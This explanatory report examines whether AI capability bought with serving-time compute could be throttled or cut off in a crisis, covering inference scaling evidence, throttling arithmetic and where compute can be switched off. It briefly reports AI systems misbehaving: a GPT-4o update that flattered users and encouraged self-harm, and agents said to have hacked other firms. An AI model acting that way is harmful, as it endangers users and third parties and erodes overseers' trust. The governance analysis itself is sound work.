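# Whether AI capability bought with serving-time compute can be withdrawn in a crisis

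## The claim and what it depends on

An AI model uses computation, or "compute", at two stages. Developers first train the model, which can take months, and then serve it, which means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Compute used in the second stage is called serving-time compute, or inference compute. Since late 2024, developers have found that a trained model often performs better with more of this compute per task. Part of what an AI system can do therefore depends on chips that are running at the time.

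This has encouraged the hope that some AI ability could be withdrawn in an emergency. Once someone has copied a trained model, no authority can get the copy back. But chips sit in buildings and draw power, so a government or a company could throttle them (reduce the compute available) or impose a cutoff (end access altogether), which would remove the ability that depended on them. On this view, ability that comes from serving-time compute is safer than ability that comes from training.

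### Training, weights and serving

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers produce these weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

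Serving normally leaves the file unchanged. The model produces its answer in fragments called tokens, each roughly a short word, and every token requires a fresh calculation with the weights. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a rough formula for the total compute C that a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of times people use the model and I the number of tokens it generates each time. For a model roughly at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord puts N at 10^12, D at 10^13 and I at 10^3. Pre-training then comes to 10^25 and a single answer to 10^15, one ten-billionth as much. The developer does the computation in the training term before anyone uses the model. The serving term grows with each request, and whoever runs the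 model has to find the chips for it. With a hundredfold increase in I, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many requests.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and serving-time compute to giving that employee 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a report instead of ten.

### Three ways to spend more on a task

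Amplification means making a fixed model perform better by using more serving-time compute on each task. The most direct method is to let the model reason for longer. Before it answers, it writes a reasoning trace, a text for its own use in which it breaks the problem into steps, tries an approach and revises it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve one puzzle, of a kind that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. A longer trace doesn't guarantee a better answer, because models become incoherent over long traces unless developers have trained them to stay coherent.

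An operator can also run the model many times on the same problem and then select or combine the results. This works best when answers are easy to check, as many programs and mathematical proofs are. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites one such technique, recursive self-aggregation, which brought the four-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B level with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.

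The third method is to run many agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop until it finishes a job. The software around it, called the scaffold, runs the loop and connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a debugger. With enough chips, an operator can start thousands of agents and split the work among them, for example by having each search a different body of code for security flaws. Goemans and colleagues count gains from scaffolds separately from gains from serving-time compute, because a scaffold is software and spreads freely once people know how to build it. A compute cutoff would stop the agents, but anyone who found other chips could still use the scaffold.

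Ord reads the research as showing that ten times the serving-time compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, and that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers reach the model over a network. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider can then monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. It has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety features, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

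*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can make such a model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but existing copies keep working. Stolen weights present the same problem.

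Before reasoning models appeared, Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, argued in an interview, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, that algorithms and data are hard to control because they are stored on hard drives and easy to copy, whereas advanced chips are physical objects. Heim was concerned with who could get access to supercomputers in the first place. The rise of serving-time compute suggested that chips might also matter after training.

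### From Ord's argument to the claim

Ord made that connection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose that training compute for the best models stays at about the GPT-4 level while serving-time compute grows a hundredfold. A thief who steals the weights saves the cost of training such a model, which was already falling by a factor of about four each year. But the thief must still pay to run the model, and at anything like commercial scale that would cost much more than the theft saved. Someone who downloads an open-weight model likewise gets the file for free but must supply the compute to run it, or "bring your own compute", as Ord put it to 80,000 Hours. Weights therefore matter less than they did, and chips matter more.

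The October 2025 revision, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more cautious than the February essay. It says serving-time compute "somewhat" lowers the importance of open-weight models, a qualifier the essay lacked. It also makes an exception for some people who steal or download weights. These people have no interest in commercial scale and want excellent performance on a handful of tasks, such as getting information about biological weapons. They can amplify heavily because they do it so rarely, and amplification increases the number of models good enough for their purpose.

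Goemans and colleagues take a similar point further, arguing that serving-time compute narrows the gap between the best proprietary models and the open-weight models behind them. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model that outperformed the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A user cut off by a proprietary provider may therefore be able to make do with an open model and a larger compute budget. Ord conceded to 80,000 Hours that a well-resourced actor might turn a modest open-weight model into something much stronger, but added that an actor with that much compute could perhaps have trained its own model.

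Ord argues that, because of cost, a copied file may be worth less to its holder than people had feared. This argument would apply even if no government intervened. Ord did not argue that anyone could withdraw capability in an emergency. That conclusion requires three premises that are not in Ord's papers: that somebody has authority over the relevant chips, that they can use it after a danger has appeared, and that using it reduces the danger.

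Some of what Ord does say counts against the claim. Training works best with all the chips in one place, while serving can run at many smaller sites. In the October paper he therefore expects data-centre monitoring, export controls and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. In the interview he was a little more hopeful and thought some control might remain possible if governments knew where the chips were.

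Other writers have come closer to the idea of withdrawal. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues for limits on AI, describes chips that would run only a licensed amount of training or inference and then switch themselves off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that if dangerous systems already exist, governance would have to concentrate on inference, because restrictions on training would come too late to have much effect. Both propose what governments should build, but neither establishes how much ability would be lost if someone used these controls.

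### Why caps on training raise the stakes

Most existing limits apply to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main ones, which count compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. Neither threshold counts serving-time compute. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice does require developers to consider it when they assess a model's risks, which helps somewhat once a model falls under the rules. Proposals for international agreements partly share this emphasis on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that four would require an authority's approval before training. Four provide for hardware kill-switches, which would stop a chip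 whatever it was running.

A developer who has reached a cap on pre-training can go on improving its systems by spending more when they run. The Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for the exchange, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual serving-time compute, or four more orders of magnitude. By this rule, it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, because 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The rule is crude, and it fails wherever performance levels off before the extra compute is used up. Still, it is fairly clear that an agreement capping only pre-training gives developers an incentive to get capability from serving-time compute instead.

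If capability at serving time is easier to withdraw, that side effect is a benefit. Negotiators could accept a cap that developers partly work around, because the extra capability would run on chips that somebody can turn off. Otherwise, the cap has only moved capability to where regulators see less of it. In an example Ord gave 80,000 Hours, a company runs a model with a million times the usual compute on one internal job. That takes no more compute than serving a million ordinary users, so an inspector who adds up the company's total might never notice.

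### Where serving-time compute makes a difference

Whether anyone can withdraw a capability depends on who has the weights and how much compute the capability takes to run. These two factors give four cases.

| | Cheap to run | Expensive to run |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights closely held** | The host ends access, and outside users lose the ability. | The host ends access, with the same result. It can also throttle heavy use and leave ordinary use alone. |
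| **Weights copied** | Holders run the model on hardware they already have. Nobody can withdraw the ability. | Holders keep the file but need many chips. Whoever controls those chips may be able to withdraw the ability. |

Running costs hardly matter in the top row. A provider can withdraw a hosted model by no longer serving it, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a US order led it to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. This would have worked equally well if both models had been small enough to run on a laptop, provided the weights had never left the company. The commentator adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that this kind of shutdown works on a licensed model, which has an owner to contact and a login to revoke, but not on open weights, the case in the bottom row.

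So dependence on serving-time compute adds something new mainly in the bottom right-hand cell, where Kimi K3 plausibly belongs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced the model in July 2026 and then published its weights, together with tools for running agents at scale. It scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models need so much compute and expertise to serve and modify that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals, but much less so about governments and large companies, which may own the chips that a cutoff would have to reach.

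The top right-hand cell also gains a little, because if someone steals the weights of an expensive hosted model, the case moves to the row below, where the need for chips is the only remaining constraint on the thief.

The table sorts capabilities rather than models, so one open-weight model can belong in both columns. A single answer from it may cost very little, while a month's work by a thousand copies costs a great deal. Capabilities can also change columns as prices fall. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suggested that prices fall by somewhat less than a factor of ten a year. At a full factor of ten, work that costs $10,000 an hour would cost $10 three years later. Ord replied that prices must eventually stop falling, but that nobody knows at what level. Until then, capabilities will continue to move from the right-hand column to the left, where a cutoff would have no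 effect.

### Five conditions

A cutoff can withdraw a dangerous capability only if five conditions all hold. If any one fails, most of the danger can remain.

1. Ability falls when compute falls. If performance has already levelled off, a throttle may remove only compute that was achieving nothing, and users will be about as capable afterwards as before.

2. Someone can cut the compute in time. For a hosted model that is the provider, or a government that can give the provider orders. For a copied model it is whoever controls the holder's chips, and that may be the holder. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

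3. What the system has already produced does little harm. A list of unpatched software flaws is a stockpiled output: it stays useful to an attacker without any further computation.

4. The ability has not moved into weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger or more heavily computed one, the teacher. A developer can use it to teach a cheap model what an amplified model worked out at great expense, and can repeat the cycle. The ability then survives in a file that costs little to run.

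5. No good substitute exists out of reach. What a cutoff achieves is the margin between what people could do before it and what they can still do with the best remaining means, such as an older model, a foreign service or an open-weight model on their own chips. A cutoff can work perfectly on the system it targets and still achieve very little, if the next best system is nearly as good.

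## How much ability is lost when serving-time compute is cut

A system can do nothing if its serving-time compute is cut off completely, but it keeps some ability if the compute is only reduced. How much it keeps depends on how steeply performance was rising with compute at the point where the reduction takes effect. Researchers measure this by giving a model a token budget for each task, raising the budget in steps and recording how many tasks the model solves at each step. The drop in tasks solved between a higher budget and a lower one shows how much ability a reduction would remove.

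### Performance rises with the logarithm of compute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, ran this kind of experiment on hacking exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the illustration of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over five points. Halving this model's compute from the 50-million-token level would lower its success rate from 30% to about 25%, and lowering it to 5% would take a 96% cut.

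Ability probably rises with the logarithm of compute because tasks differ so widely in length. AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Each tenfold increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent complete another band of longer tasks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same relation mathematically by treating reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills that the model learned in training.

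A limit on compute per task removes the longest tasks first. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking task that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models, this was roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens and two hours with 2.5 million, so cutting the token budget for every task by 95% would shorten it by about six-sevenths. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

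### Where the gains stop

On some tasks, performance levels off early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the AISI article, reports tests of six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) with far more tokens than testers usually allow. The table gives the average gain from the extra tokens.

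| Benchmark | Usual budget per task | Largest budget tested | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (jobs done through typed commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
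| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models differed widely and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, but the contrast is still large. Cutting the budget for medical questions by more than 99%, from 10 million tokens to 16,000, would lower the score by a third of a point. On the two software benchmarks, a moderate cut would also have almost no effect, but a severe one would lower performance. AISI found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens had raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%.

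AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an attack. To test the value of checking, McFadyen and colleagues let models answer the same questions from Humanity's Last Exam repeatedly. The further attempts added 25 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was right, and nine points when they were not.

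Cutting serving-time compute can remove much of a model's hacking ability, because an attack either works or fails. But if questions about biological weapons behave like the medical questions in HealthBench, a model will answer them about as well with a tiny budget as with a huge one, so cutting compute would do little to limit dangerous advice. That comparison is a guess, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that the flat HealthBench result may be partly due to their software or their grading.

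The steep part of the curve also moves as models improve. In an update on its hacking tests, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The same limit had prevented earlier models from completing these tasks. Newer models also make better use of very large budgets, so a throttle still prevents them from completing their hardest tasks, but each generation can do more with the compute that remains.

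### The exchange rate with training

The rate at which serving-time compute can substitute for training compute shows roughly how far a cut in serving-time compute would set a model back. Ord took this rate from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, who published their estimate in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They compared five techniques, including longer reasoning and repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or serving in return for somewhat more than one in the other. Where a computer can easily check answers, they thought six extra orders of magnitude of serving-time compute could replace three of training compute.

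In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the rule against recent models. To score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the tradeoff at 1.4 orders of magnitude more serving-time compute for each order of magnitude less training compute, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders.

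Either figure roughly supports Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the usual serving-time compute raises a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27. But the new data suggest that such a model may not be able to make use of 10,000 times the tokens. Scores levelled off in every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that this slightly weakens Ord's worry. On most benchmarks, though, the token budget at which scores level off has grown over time.

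DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, is a real case close to Ord's example. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that it used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the extra tokens contributed.

Cutting the compute for each task by 99%, or two orders of magnitude, is equivalent to cutting training compute by about 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four to five times a year. At that rate, this cut sets users back by about two years of growth in training compute, and by less after accounting for better algorithms. Throttling can't reduce a model's ability below the level it reaches with the same weights in a short answer that uses little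 compute.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more compute is to try again, and here the effect of a throttle is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 attempts succeeds 95% of the time. Cutting compute by 99% leaves three attempts, which lowers the chance of a success to about 3% and removes nearly all of the ability.

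The result is quite different for other values of p. If a single attempt works half the time, three attempts still succeed in 87.5% of cases, so the same throttle makes little difference. If a single attempt works once in 100,000 times, 300 attempts succeed in only 0.3% of cases, so there was hardly any ability to remove. The throttle matters for values of p between these, where one attempt will probably fail and the full budget will probably succeed. Better training can take a task out of this range by raising p.

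The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the one success among 300 attempts, which is another reason checkable tasks gain most. Real attempts are also not fully independent. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback, more than 90% of the runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model began repeating the same answer. Those runs had tokens left, and a throttle could have removed the unused tokens without changing the result.

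Many tasks have better and worse solutions rather than simple success or failure. For these tasks, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one set of independent attempts is ten times as large as another, the best attempt overall has a 10 in 11 chance of coming from the larger set, because it is equally likely to be any of the attempts. An actor that loses 90% of its compute can therefore expect to do worse than before in 10 cases out of 11, though not necessarily by much.

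Liu and colleagues compared this benchmark with real agents that worked on a problem for up to 100 million tokens. At first, several agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, because they could build on their earlier work. Later they improved more slowly, and starting again became a better use of tokens. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave better solutions than one long session or ten short ones.

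The repeated-attempts formula does not depend on when the attempts take place. Someone who can make only three a day reaches 300 after 100 days, and then has the same 95% chance of success as someone who made all 300 on the first day.

### Fewer tasks, or one task at full strength

Throttling a company's chips limits the total amount of work they can do, but not how the company divides that work. Suppose a company has enough chips for a million ordinary tasks a day and a government cuts this by 99%. The company can then do 10,000 ordinary tasks a day, or it can put all the remaining compute into a single task. That task would get 10,000 times the ordinary amount, the same multiple as in Ord's example.

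Ord notes that operators can choose to scale up only a small fraction of their tasks, by a factor of 100,000 for instance, whereas a larger training run makes every task more expensive. An actor whose compute is cut can likewise give what remains to its most important task, which loses nothing until the remaining compute falls below what that task needs. That amount can be very small. AISI's hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

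### The Navier–Stokes run

Some tasks need far more serving-time compute. In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that under a smooth outside force the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

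Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours supply 880,000 agent-hours. If a throttle had cut OpenAI to 100 agents, a 99% reduction, they would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, to supply the same amount. On this reckoning, the throttle would have delayed the proof by about a year without preventing it or reducing its value.

The count of agent-hours is probably too high. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes after a separate group had spent about 50 hours solving a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. If that group started at the same time as the others and the full 10,000 agents worked only during the remaining 38 hours, the total is nearer 380,000 agent-hours, which 100 agents could supply in a little over five months.

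The Euler result took nearly 100 agents, so a company limited to 100 agents could have produced it just as quickly if it had picked that problem. OpenAI also decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result, and gave that result to the agents as a starting point.

### Does the work divide freely?

The estimate of a year assumes that an agent-hour contributes the same amount whether 100 agents are working or 10,000. Some of the work in most projects has to happen in sequence, however. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest speed-up that N workers can achieve when a share f of the work can run in parallel:

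speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Under Amdahl's law, if half the work must happen in sequence, adding workers can at most double the speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents, given 20 small programming jobs each. Adding agents sped up the work when most of the jobs were independent, but gained almost nothing when most jobs had to wait for others. Even on the independent jobs, the average speedup was below the law's limit.

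Cutting an actor's compute causes less delay when some of the work must be done in sequence, because the large team was never getting the full benefit of its size. The table applies Amdahl's law to a cut from 10,000 agents to 100.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Time needed, compared with 10,000 agents | An 88-hour job then takes about |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 times | 1 year |
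| 99.99% | 50 times | 6 months |
| 99.9% | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 99% | 2 times | 1 week |

A very small sequential share is enough to reduce a year to weeks. The Navier–Stokes run clearly had some sequential work, because after the groups had worked apart for a time, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect their most useful ideas and pass them on. Between such steps the agents seem to have worked mostly alone. They sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. That rate suggests a high parallel share, but it isn't precise enough to tell 99.9% from 99.99%, and that difference changes the time by nearly five months.

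Smaller teams also lose less effort to coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient at first, but communication and duplicated work then reduced the gains. A team of 10,000 may therefore use many agent-hours that a team of 100 would not need.

Anthropic has come close to testing how much ability is lost when compute is cut. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two efforts to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by hand. The first effort took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The second took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens. The second team was at least ten times as large and about nine times as fast, but it also had a newer model and 47 intermediate results from the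 first effort, so the comparison is weak evidence of the exact effect of team size. The smaller team still finished the proof, though it took about ten days longer.

A small team could do worse than the table suggests. Each of 100 agents would have to write 1.3 billion tokens for the team to reach 130 billion. That is 13 times the length of the longest sessions in the study by Liu and colleagues, where agents were already slowing down. The team would have to keep starting new sessions and handing over what it had learned. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively until they moved to a platform built for such work. A team of 100 can also pursue fewer approaches at once, and may come to the right one late.

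A year looks like a reasonable upper estimate of the delay if a team manages its work well, but a poor guide otherwise. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which is sceptical of large teams, argues that adding agents mostly makes a system faster and does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems it can solve. If that is right, removing agents mostly slows the system down. A long delay also gives the actor time to benefit from falling prices. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly.

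### Which crises a throttle can help with

Cutting compute works best against harm that depends on the number of tasks. An operation that uses AI to defraud a million people, or to probe thousands of networks for weaknesses, can't do as much harm by concentrating its compute on one target. With 1% of the compute, it reaches roughly 1% of the targets, though the harm will fall by somewhat less than 99% because the operators will keep the most profitable ones.

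A throttle can also help when the danger lies in speed. Suppose attackers are looking for a flaw in widely used software, and defenders need three weeks to find and repair it. The defenders will finish first if the throttle stretches the attackers' search from four days to five weeks, but not if it stretches the search only to one week. The table shows that the outcome can depend on whether 99.9% or 99% of the search runs in parallel. Defenders who rely on AI need an exemption, or the throttle slows them too.

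Actors who don't yet know what to look for are also vulnerable to compute cuts. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, more than twice as many as they wrote for Navier–Stokes. An actor whose compute is cut has to skip much of this exploration or take longer over it.

Throttling compute can at best delay a patient effort with a single definite goal. An actor left with 1 per cent of the tokens from the Navier–Stokes run would still have 1.3 billion, enough for 26 attempts to hack a single network at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens each, with no loss of quality. A government would have to cut that actor's compute almost to zero to prevent even one such attempt, which costs about $10.

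## Where compute can be cut, by whom and how fast

Somebody could cut off an actor's compute at five points, from a customer's account at an AI company to the power supply of a data centre. Cutoffs lower in the table generally reach more of the people an authority might want to stop, but they also shut off more harmless use.

| Where the cut happens | Who operates the switch | What stops | What else stops |
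|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's account | The AI provider | That customer's use of hosted models | The customer's legitimate work |
| A whole model | The AI provider | Everyone's use of the hosted model | Products and defences that rely on it |
| Rented chips | The cloud company | Whatever the customer runs on them, including copied models | The customer's other computing |
| The chip itself | Whoever issues its operating licence | All work on the chip | Harmless AI work on the same chip |
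| Electrical power | The site's operator, or the electricity company for outside supply | The whole site | Ordinary computing in the same building |

### A customer's account

The company that serves a hosted model can slow or end one customer's access, and its usage policy normally lets it do so without asking a court or regulator. Ansari's *Beyond Training* defines an off-switch for serving as a set of increasingly drastic powers: limiting a customer's rate of requests, suspending the customer, retiring a version of a model and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform. Anthropic's published policy covers throttling, suspending and terminating a customer. Retiring a model is deliberately slow, and OpenAI gives notice by email and on its website so that customers have time to switch. Ansari cites no provider with a published procedure for shutting down its platform in a catastrophe.

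Providers already cap every customer's use, so tightening a cap takes no new equipment. But the usual caps would hardly hinder a single dangerous task. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier let a customer submit 30,000 tokens a minute, and its highest tier up to 10 million. AISI's hacking tests allowed an agent up to 50 million tokens. If all of these were input tokens, a customer on the lowest tier could submit them in 28 hours and one on the highest tier in five minutes.

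Suspending an account presumably takes effect within minutes, but it fails against people who come back under other names or spread their requests over many accounts. Ansari rated thirteen of twenty serving-time mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state, such as an intelligence service. If the suspended account belongs to a firm that has built a product on the model, the firm's customers lose the product too.

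### A whole model at its provider

A provider can also withdraw a model from all users, as Anthropic did under a US order in June 2026. Leading models are often sold through several companies, and a complete withdrawal has to cover all of them. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell access to Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms. Google has procedures for revoking access to some of the most capable models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

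A company can withdraw its own model at any time, subject to its contracts, but a government needs a legal power to force a withdrawal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include among their open research questions whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, under which powers and through what chain of command.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market. Under the law, reproduced on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these requests, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as requirements backed by the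 Commission's power to fine.

The European Commission ordinarily starts with technical discussions with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice". It keeps formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, for cases where discussion isn't enough. Before requesting a measure, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare.

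The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission can keep a model off the market if a first examination of the evidence points to an infringement (a prima facie finding). The article on interim measures sets no waiting period, whereas a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

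This emergency power has two gaps. It depends on an apparent infringement, so it doesn't obviously cover a provider that has followed every rule and still has a dangerous model. It also concerns the European market, so a provider could probably comply by blocking European customers while still running the same model for everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about how far the underlying law, the AI Act, reached, and that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms.

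### The cloud company

Many people who run a copied model use rented chips, and the company renting them out can stop these users even though the model's developer can't. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier companion to *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that cloud companies can suspend an account, limit it to fewer AI chips or refuse to run an unlicensed model. They already do much of this for commercial reasons.

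To bill their customers, they also record the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the power and the network traffic, all without reading the customers' data. One proposal that Ansari describes would have them add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a regulatory threshold. This could catch someone training a large model, but not someone using a copied model for a $10 hacking run, which takes far too little compute to stand out.

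Once a cloud company knows which account to close, it should be able to close it about as quickly as an AI provider could. A government might rely on the company's terms of service, but it needs a legal power to compel an unwilling company, as it does with an AI provider. An identity check also has to link the account to a real customer. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

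Customers can avoid these controls by moving to a cloud company in a less strict country, or by splitting their work among several companies so that none of them sees the total. A cloud company can't cut off users who own their chips. Closing an account may also shut down unrelated services the customer runs on it, such as a website or a payroll system.

### A state that runs its own models

All the controls so far depend on a company that cooperates or obeys. Ansari tested what happens without that cooperation. Of the twenty mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, six monitor AI use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Fifteen have commercial foundations, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, but that technology may not be reliable enough for a regulator. For example, a provider may count tokens accurately for billing without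 giving outsiders any way to check the count.

Ansari then rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of resources and four roles: the developer, the organisation that serves the model, the user and someone who retrains the model. Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against a highly capable state that serves the model itself, and three give partial protection. The off-switch is among the seventeen because the state would control it.

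The three partial exceptions are secure hardware that can prove what it is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. Ansari argues that rate limits would work because even a state with its own servers must go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. That claim is doubtful for a state that owns enough chips, and a state with one dangerous purpose may not need commercial scale.

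The off-switch also rates poorly against a highly capable person who retrains the model, but that rating is too harsh for a cutoff. Retraining can remove safeguards in the model's own behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, but the provider can still suspend the retrained model on its own servers. Ansari acknowledges that such outside controls can survive.

The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed with five and differed by one point on the other two. But the result for states doesn't depend on such fine judgements, because it follows from who controls the servers. To stop a state, or a company that ignores the law, an outside authority would have to reach the hardware.

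### The chip itself

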